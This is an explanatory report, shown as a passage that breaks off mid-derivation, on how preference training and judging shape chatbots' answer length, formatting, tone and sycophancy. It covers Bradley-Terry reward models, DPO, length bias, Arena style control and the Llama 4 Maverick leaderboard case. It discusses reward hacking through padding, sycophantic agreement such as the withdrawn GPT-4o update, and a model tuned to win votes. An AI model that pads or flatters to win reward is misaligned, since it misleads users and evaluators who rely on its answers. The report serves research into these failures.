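# How user preference feedback shapes the length, tone and agreeableness of chatbot answers

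## How ratings of answers become a chatbot's habits

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies train these models in stages, one of which uses judgements about which of several answers to a question is better. This has made chatbots much more useful, but it also means that a model can learn whatever qualities the judges favour. They may prefer an answer because it is right, but also because it is long, neatly laid out, friendly, or in agreement with the person who asked. The effects can reach the public quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it had made the model noticeably more eager to please.

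### The stages of training

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. For Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI with published data and code for every step, this first stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model fresh from pre-training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in online gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has been through the later stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

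Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People or other models write examples of good answers, and developers train the model to imitate them. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose method most later work followed, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, while the chat version of Olmo 3 used about 2.2 million. The model also copies the length and manner of the examples, so SFT already gives it a usual length and manner of answering.

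Preference optimisation then trains the model on comparisons between answers instead of giving it one answer to copy. Developers use records of which answers a person or program judged better, called preference data, to make answers of the better kind more likely. When people make the judgements and the training method is reinforcement learning (adjusting a program to raise a numerical reward), the process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert points out that, unlike in SFT, the training signal applies to the whole answer instead of to each token, and it includes examples of what to avoid. He describes this stage as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify, which is why it can so easily change an answer's length and tone.

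Training on human feedback can greatly increase how much raters like a model's answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that their raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

In addition to training on people's opinions of answers, many developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical result or runs tests on code. OpenAI says it rewards ChatGPT for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules and liked by users, and that it gives each of these its own weight. How much a rater's taste matters therefore depends on the weight the developer gives it.

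The system prompt comes last. It is a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. It takes effect at once and does not change the trained model. OpenAI used one as a stopgap against the GPT-4o update while it prepared the full withdrawal, which took about a day.

### Who judges, and what they see

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the raters had to guess what the customer had wanted, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses could be wrong. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a different rater would have reversed roughly one judgment in four.

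The raters' judgments reflected written instructions as well as their own taste. The instructions told them to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they graded the finished models. The group had only 40 people and worked almost wholly in English. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, still lists the narrow range of raters among the method's main limits. But a second set of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters, so the model had learned more than the original group's individual preferences.

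Unlike contractors, users know what they meant by the question and read the answer in the middle of their own conversation. OpenAI collects their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, asks visitors to compare answers from anonymous models. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer without comparing it to another, and it doesn't record the user's reason. People also often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice a confident mistake. Users have a personal stake that contractors lack, so someone who wrote a business plan reads praise for it differently than a contractor would.

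Increasingly, the judge is another language model, called an LLM judge, which is given the prompt, the candidate answers and grading instructions. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score answers from a range of models, and used the worst as the rejected answer in each pair. For other pairs they used no judge, and instead labelled an answer from a large model (Qwen3 32B) as better and one from a very small model (Qwen3 0.6B) as worse, assuming that the large model usually does better. The approach is inexpensive and it improved their benchmark scores. But Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the target of training is then one model's approximation of human judgement, including that model's blind spots.

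### From votes to a score

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer, and a pile of comparisons does not supply one. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

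Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The odds in favour of A are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the difference between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.41. If 90% had preferred A, the difference would be ln 9, about 2.2. An even split gives a difference of zero. Only the difference matters, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change any prediction.

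This step discards information about how strongly each rater preferred an answer and why. The figure is 0.41 whether every rater slightly preferred A, or 60% were certain of A and 40% were equally certain of B. It is also 0.41 whether raters chose A for its accuracy or its charm.

Developers cannot collect votes on every possible answer, so they train a reward model to predict the scores. In InstructGPT this was itself a language model, altered so that its output was a single number. For each comparison, training pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's by minimising

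−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

A ranking of nine answers yields 36 such comparisons. After training, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen, using the features that tended to distinguish preferred answers in its training data. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on rankings from four-fifths of their raters and tested them on rankings from the rest, the models predicted the preferred answer only about 70% of the time.

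### From a score to a changed model

With a reward model in hand, developers could simply train the chatbot to score as high as possible. That would be unwise, because a reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble those it learned from. The standard objective therefore includes a brake. In words: find the model whose answers earn the highest average reward, after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. In symbols:

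maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model, normally the product of SFT. E is the average over prompts and π's answers to them. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's. β sets the strength of the penalty on that movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is there to keep the model where the reward model is accurate and to stop it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

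This objective has an exact solution. The ideal trained model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Return to answers A and B, and suppose that the reference model writes them equally often and nothing else. With β at 1, the difference of 0.41 makes A 1.5 times as likely as B, so the model writes A 60% of the time, just as the raters voted. With β at 0.1 the exponent is ten times as large, A becomes about 58 times as likely, and the model writes it 98% of the time. A modest majority among raters has turned into a near-fixed habit. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, but the direction is the same: less brake means more optimisation pressure. (Notation varies here. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define β the other way up, so that a larger β means more pressure.)

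Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to write the reward in terms of the model itself, as β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Developers can therefore train the chatbot directly on pairs of answers. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The original experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 uses DPO at 32 billion. Removing the reward model does not clean the data, so the chatbot still learns any taste that is consistent across the pairs.

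Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the chatbot's parameters. The system draws N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model favors. A single answer has a 10% chance of being in the tenth of the chatbot's answers that the reward model rates most highly, while the best of 16 has about an 81% chance. If many answers in that top tenth are long or flattering, users will often see such answers.

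### Length, tone and agreement

Verbosity is length that adds nothing the user needs, so a word count alone is not enough to detect it. Lambert compares two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark room. The other uses headings and lists, and adds morning light, what to do when lying awake, and when to see a clinician. A person with a persistent problem could use most of the longer answer, but much of it would get in the way for someone who wanted a quick tip. InstructGPT was more clearly verbose when it gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, as it sometimes did.

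In this report, the length of an answer means the length of the text the user receives as the reply. It excludes the chain of reasoning that many recent models write before they reply, which products often hide or collapse. Olmo 3 Think writes out this reasoning, unlike Olmo 3 Instruct. A long chain of reasoning may add delay and expense, but the answer that follows can be a single sentence.

An answer's tone can be warm or blunt, formal or chatty, confident or tentative. Lambert gives the example of a user who panics the night before a presentation. A blunt chatbot tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while a warm one first says that the stress is normal and then gives much the same advice. Neither reply contains a falsehood, so a chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, though the two can easily occur together.

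Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or praising a user when the facts or the situation call for correction or qualification. Shapira and colleagues give a narrower definition that researchers can compute. They score how strongly an answer endorses the user's stance, then average the scores over only the prompts in which that stance is false. They also exclude errors of ignorance, which a model would make even if the user had expressed no view. To distinguish those errors from sycophancy, an experimenter has to ask the same question with and without the user's opinion.

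When a user asks whether they were right to cut off a friend, the answer can't be checked like a sum. Social sycophancy is the endorsement of a user's actions or self-image rather than a checkable claim. It includes uncritical moral approval and more praise than the user's work deserves. Since approval is sometimes deserved, researchers who want to measure the excess have to compare the chatbot's answers with an outside standard, such as other people's judgement, and the accuracy of the measurement depends on that standard.

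These distinctions matter because a rater's vote doesn't record them. Useful detail and padding both make an answer longer, and deserved and undeserved agreement may be equally pleasant to read. Wang and colleagues treat verbosity and sycophancy as two cases of one process, in which a feature that is easy to produce correlates with approval in the data, and training then increases that feature whether or not the answers improve. They use "proxy gap" to mean the difference between what developers want and what the reward measures. How well this account fits the evidence depends on which properties other than quality earn reward, and on how rewarding them changes a chatbot's answers.

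## Why longer answers earn higher reward

Length is the easiest property to study among those that can earn reward without making an answer better, because counting words takes no judgement. Raters choose the longer of two answers somewhat more often than the shorter one. A reward model trained to predict those choices learns to score longer answers more highly, which is called length bias. Preference optimisation then makes high-scoring answers more common, so the chatbot's answers get longer.

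### What an extra word is worth

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is 200 words longer, and 60% of raters choose it. As in the earlier example, this corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.41. If reward rises linearly with length, each extra word adds 0.41 / 200, or about 0.002.

Even a small reward per word can decide which answer wins. Suppose a system uses best-of-N sampling on 16 equally good answers. Only length separates the scores, so the longest answer wins every time, even though 40% of raters would have chosen the shorter answer in the original comparison. If the lengths follow a bell curve with an average of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, the longest of the 16 will average about 288 words. A reward of 0.0001 a word would give the same result, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

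Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the reward. For the same bell curve, the ideal solution given earlier raises the average length by

(reward per word) × (standard deviation)² / β

When β is 1, the average answer grows by 0.002 × 2,500 / 1, or 5 words. When β is 0.1, it grows by 50 words, from 200 to 250.

Answers usually differ in quality as well as length, and extra length can make up for a defect. For example, an answer that 69% of raters would prefer at equal length only ties with a worse answer that is 400 words longer. In real reward models, reward doesn't rise in a straight line with length, and the effect of each extra word depends on the question, but the example shows how a mild preference for length can have a large effect.

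### How much of RLHF was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in language models with 7 billion parameters, using three sets of preference data. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as better. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers in each pair, and the one it wrote under worse instructions (for example, to be unhelpful) counted as worse.

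| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to greater length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the SFT model, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the SFT model, reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

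To get the third row, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, RLHF raised the reward by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. Few answers from before and after training were similar in length, so the 0.02 figure is uncertain. When the researchers strengthened the KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the share of the gain not due to length rose to 15%. Stack's figure is high because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training and had little room to grow.

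For the last row, Singhal and colleagues discarded the reward model and rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. This reproduced almost the whole gain from ordinary RLHF. However, the win rates come from 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these may favour length too.

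In the same experiment, the researchers also took the longest of eight answers from the SFT model. These answers were longer than those of the model trained for length, but they won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Training for length had therefore changed something besides length. The researchers hypothesize that the KL penalty discourages repetition and rambling, so the model lengthens its answers mainly by adding richer description. Without the penalty, the length-trained model's win rates fell to 53% and 51%. The experiment shows that these reward models added little to what a crude length target could achieve, but I would be wary of concluding that RLHF is "just length".

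The reward models' scores also depended on length far more than the raters' choices had. WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length (1 would be a perfect match). Singhal and colleagues traced this to the way the reward model learned. It gave nearly equal scores to the two answers in most training pairs. Among the pairs it predicted confidently, the longer answer had usually won when the prediction was right, and the shorter answer had usually won when it was wrong. When most comparisons are hard to predict, an easy cue that works slightly more often than chance can largely determine the score. Balancing the data so that longer answers no longer won more often only reduced the correlation on RLCD from 0.67 to 0.62.

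### When a language model is the judge

Replacing human raters with an LLM judge at first made the preference for longer answers worse. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), Saito, Wataoka and colleagues had one model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of these answers, judging each pair in both orders. When the lengths differed greatly, it almost always chose the longer answer.

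The longer blog posts may have been better, so Saito and colleagues turned to a set of conversations that people had already compared. These people also tended to prefer longer answers. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they chose the longer answer, but much less often when they chose the shorter one. The researchers based a bias score on the gap between these two rates of agreement, with zero meaning no gap. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. The score measures how far a judge departs from people's preference for length, so it can't show whether that preference is sound.

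Recent judges vary more in their preference for length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. Each model's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Across 50 pairs, Claude's score amounts to only six more verdicts for the shorter answer than for the longer one, so its preference for shorter answers is much less certain than Llama's preference for longer ones.

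In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), all 21 LLM judges had a verbosity bias below 0.011 on MT-Bench, a common set of test questions. The researchers used a single grading prompt and one fixed measure of length differences, and they caution against assuming that the bias has disappeared elsewhere. Soumik's results support that caution. How much an LLM judge favors longer answers depends on the model and the test, so a developer who uses one to label preference data can't assume that it is neutral about length.

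### Whether the bias has changed sign

Reward models have changed too, partly because developers now select training data to discourage verbosity. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. One, from 2023, is built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller kind of language model. The other four are recent and rank near the top of RewardBench2, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer.

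The researchers prepared three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a wrong one averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477 words. They counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. A model with no length bias would do so equally often for the short and padded versions.

| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins, after correction |
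|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model's rise to 83.7% came from picking the correct answers because they were long, rather than from better judgement. When answers were of similar length, it did no better than chance. All four newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded. The worst, AllenAI-Llama-8B, ranked a shorter wrong answer above a padded correct one almost 44% of the time.

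On this test, the bias now runs against longer answers. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers overcorrecting for the old preference for length. That is plausible, but the five models also differ in size, design and other training data. Part of the drop may also reflect clumsy writing, since a language model with only 8 billion parameters wrote the padded versions.

The same study's other measurements do not show a general reversal. Across the varied answers in RewardBench2, all five reward models still gave longer answers higher scores, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. But these correlations pool answers to different questions. If questions that need long answers also tend to receive higher scores, the correlation will be positive even if length itself has no effect on a reward model's scores. Training and best-of-N compare answers to the same question, so correlations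 within a question are more relevant.

Those were small. On general instructions from AlpacaEval, another common test set, they ranged from −0.06 to +0.17, with only AllenAI-Llama-8B below zero. On mathematics problems they were +0.30 for the DeBERTa model and between −0.02 and +0.03 for the four newer ones. Ordinary variation in the length of answers to a mathematics problem thus barely affected the newer models' scores, but these models scored a correct answer lower when someone had deliberately stretched it to nearly three times its length. The old bias has weakened in these models, and heavy padding can now lower reward, but reward models in general do not now prefer short answers.

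### Taking length out of the score

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without retraining. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. The researchers averaged these points for the padded correct answers, did the same for the short correct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, p, along which the two groups differ. They scaled p to length one and removed that component from every answer's list of numbers, h:

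h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4) and the length direction is (1, 0), the corrected point is (0, 4). The reward model then computes its score from the corrected point. This works whether a reward model favours or penalises length, because the subtraction removes the length information that the score would have used.

The correction reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's gap between short and long correct answers from 25 percentage points to about 6, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 14 to 3. Skywork-Llama-8B's improvement was not statistically significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a best-of-64 test on new mathematics problems, the average size of the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of selected answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

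The method has limits. For the AlpacaEval test, the researchers built a new direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics. Even so, correcting AllenAI-Llama-8B made the answers it selected worse, and they won only 46% of length-adjusted comparisons against the uncorrected baseline. In the smallest Skywork model, removing one direction did not erase all the information about length.

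Agreement with the user was much harder to remove. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, the models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an "agreement" direction had inconsistent effects, and when it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it tended to reduce agreement with correct ones too. A reward model can often judge answers without information about their length, but it has to distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones.

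### Whether raters are right to prefer longer answers

Longer answers often contain more information, so preferring them isn't necessarily a bias. Preference data alone can't show whether raters valued completeness or word count. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, many different reward functions can explain the same set of comparisons. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change either completeness or word count and hold the other fixed.

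In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and divided an answer's quality into two parts. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimated by conditional entropy (roughly, how hard the text is to predict from the question). "Desirability" covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse.

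In these tests, GPT-4 favoured answers with more relevant information, and extra length alone did not help. When the researchers pasted three copies of an answer together, the result won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details lost by a wide margin. Answers that GPT-4 had written with instructions to be detailed beat its ordinary answers, which in turn beat its concise ones. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

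This is good evidence against a crude preference for word count, but it doesn't show that the extra material was useful. Conditional entropy rises with any text that is hard to predict, whether or not the reader needs it. Hu and colleagues themselves give an example in which GPT-4 chose a verbose discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while people chose a more concise answer.

Soumik tested both readings on the same judges. Besides the 50 expanded pairs, he made 25 pairs by cutting a complete answer short, so that the longer version contained more content. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o therefore rewarded length when it added missing content, but not when the answer was only expanded. Llama and the two Gemini models rewarded length in both cases, so the term "bias" is justified for them.

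Wrong answers offer another test of whether judges favor length itself, since extra length does not make an answer correct. The 2023 DeBERTa model did well with long correct answers, but its success had nothing to do with their correctness. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for over-long answers, cites earlier work in which GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong. Saito and colleagues describe a test in which researchers lengthened lists by repeating items already on them. This fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%.

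All of these controlled tests used models as judges. The evidence for human raters is weaker. In the WebGPT votes and the conversations that Saito and colleagues used, people tended to prefer longer answers, but the data do not show why. The raters may have wanted the detail, or taken length as a sign of effort in answers they could not check. An experiment that gave people padded and unpadded versions of the same answer would help separate these explanations.

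Even if the raters were entirely right, the trained chatbot could become verbose. Suppose the longer answers in the data won 60% of the time only because they contained more useful facts. A reward model that learned length as a shortcut would still add 0.41 to the reward for 200 additional words, and the chatbot could earn this increase with padding. The link between length and content also makes the problem hard to fix. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward, answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

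## Separating length and formatting from quality

A preference for long answers raises verbose models in public rankings and affects the reward that developers train on. Researchers have tried to correct both problems in much the same way, by estimating how much of the judges' preference is associated with length and subtracting it. The corrections to rankings are easier to follow because the votes and adjustments are public.

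### From votes to a ranking

Visitors to Arena (formerly LMArena) write their own prompts and learn the names of the two models they are comparing only after voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible don't count towards the ranking.

The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, with one difference from its use in training. A reward model gives every answer its own score, while Arena gives every model a single score, β, that applies to all of its answers:

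P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right)

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the scores that best fit all the votes. Arena publishes these scores on a scale like chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time.

A high score means that people often choose a model's answers, for whatever reason. In 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, shared sixth place with much larger ones, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group behind the site, tested whether style explained these rankings.

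### Style control

LMSYS added four features of the answers to the regression: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The formula becomes

P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z compares the two answers on one feature. For length it starts as

(length_left − length_right) / (length_left + length_right)

Dividing the difference between two answers' values for a feature by their sum makes the difference proportional. For length, 500 tokens against 520 gives about −0.02, while 20 against 40 gives −0.33. LMSYS then normalises the result so that the four features are comparable.

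Each γ measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning. Suppose models A and B meet a thousand times, and A's answer is much longer than B's in some battles but only slightly longer in others. If A wins more often when the gap is larger, the γ for length goes up. A's β then estimates how well A would do against B if their answers had the same length and formatting.

LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

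| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length mattered far more than the other features. If the normalised features are in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer whose length advantage over its rival was one standard deviation above average would win about 56% of the time against an equally strong model. The same advantage in lists would win less than 51% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient then included some of the effect of length.

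The adjustment changed the ranking considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings when length and formatting were controlled for, and two Claude models rose. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place into a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini dropped from fourth to eleventh. Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the control for formatting than from the control for length, so it may have lost more votes for its plain layout than for its brevity. Neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores, however, so a small change can move a model several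 places. LMArena later began publishing a range of ranks for each model alongside its single rank.

Style control uses existing votes on answers whose lengths were not randomly assigned. LMSYS acknowledges that a longer answer may also be better. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression would then attribute some of the benefit of good reasoning to length and underrate a model that reasons well.

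The effect of style also depends on the product. In August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for chatbots that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. *Search Arena* (2026) analysed about 12,000 votes on such chatbots and found that users' choices were influenced by the number of citations and the kinds of source, which the four features chosen for ordinary chat would not measure.

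Other ranking systems have the same problem. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load. Arena has since used extra features to account for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026 it added one for a tendency to favour the answer on the left, and another for the advantage a model gets when a model from the same company wrote the earlier turns of the conversation.

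### Tone and emojis

Models on Arena had meanwhile become more expressive. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added each answer's tone and number of emojis to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, sorted the tone into five classes, from very negative (angry or sarcastic, for example) to very positive (extremely enthusiastic).

Length remained the largest influence, with a coefficient of 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for very positive answers, 0.015 for positive ones, −0.026 for neutral ones and −0.043 for negative ones. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

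The raw win rates, which don't adjust for length or for which models wrote the answers, show a larger effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures overstate the effect of tone itself if stronger models also tend to write more cheerful answers. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of these votes come from users who had told the chatbot to make fun of them.

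Emojis had almost no effect, with a coefficient of −0.004. This seems to conflict with *From Lists to Emojis*, which reports strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models. The two results could both hold if emojis usually come with a cheerful tone, because people might then choose answers with emojis more often even though the emojis add nothing once the regression accounts for tone.

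### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Collecting human votes takes time, so developers also use AlpacaEval, an automated test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. As LLM judges can favour length too, Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version in 2024. It fits this regression to GPT-4's verdicts:

log-odds of a win = (θ_model − θ_reference) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + prompt term

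The first part is the difference in quality between the model and the reference. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The prompt term accounts for some instructions suiting one model better than another. The length-controlled win rate is the average chance of a win across all prompts when the second part is set to zero.

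The tanh function makes the effect of length level off. It is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the reference and 0.995 for one three standard deviations longer, so extreme length adds little more. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the reference but always writes answers one standard deviation longer, and the judge's φ is 0.5. Ignoring the prompt term, the model's ordinary win rate is 59% and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

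In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) compared AlpacaEval win rates with the average length of answers. The best open-source models matched strong proprietary models on the ordinary win rate but were well behind them at comparable lengths.

The control adjusts only for length, so the judge's other preferences still affect the score. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that LLM judges' preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following, and that the judges weighted style more heavily than factual accuracy. A high length-controlled win rate is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers are correct.

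### The Llama 4 Maverick case

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, this was higher than GPT-4o's score and slightly lower than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" in its announcement, and testers found that this was not the model Meta had released.

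LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving Meta's experimental Llama 4 model. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. The model ranked second without style control, but fell to fifth, with a score of 1307, when LMArena controlled for style. The scores with and without style control come from different regressions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how many points the model gained from its style.

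The organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, they also promised to update their policies and add the released model to the site. By 12 April that model ranked 32nd. The Decoder cautions that score differences between models were often marginal, and that older systems such as Qwen 2.5 then ranked above widely used Claude models.

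Still, style control lowered the experimental model by only three places, while the released model ranked 30 places below it. Ranks are a rough measure, but the gap suggests that tuning for votes had changed more than length, headings, lists and bold text. Tone may also have changed, since the experimental model fell further when Chen and colleagues controlled for it.

The site also hosted unreleased models other than Meta's. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of two million battles and 243 models, found that an undisclosed policy had let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Selecting the best result inflates the score even if every variant is equally good. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of ten equal variants will score about 15 points too high on average.

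Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a company that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Companies may still test several variants, but the winner's score stays "preliminary" until the public version has collected enough new votes. These votes remove the benefit of a lucky score, but a company can still tune a model for voters' tastes as long as it releases that model.

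### Charging for length in training

An adjusted ranking leaves the models themselves unchanged. To make a chatbot's answers shorter, developers have to correct the reward, and the simplest way is to charge for every token:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − α|y|

Here |y| is the length of answer y and α is the penalty per token. In the earlier example, where each extra word raised the score by about 0.002, a penalty of 0.002 per word would cancel the advantage.

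DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract the charge. Park and colleagues therefore put it into the training objective and derived the method again:

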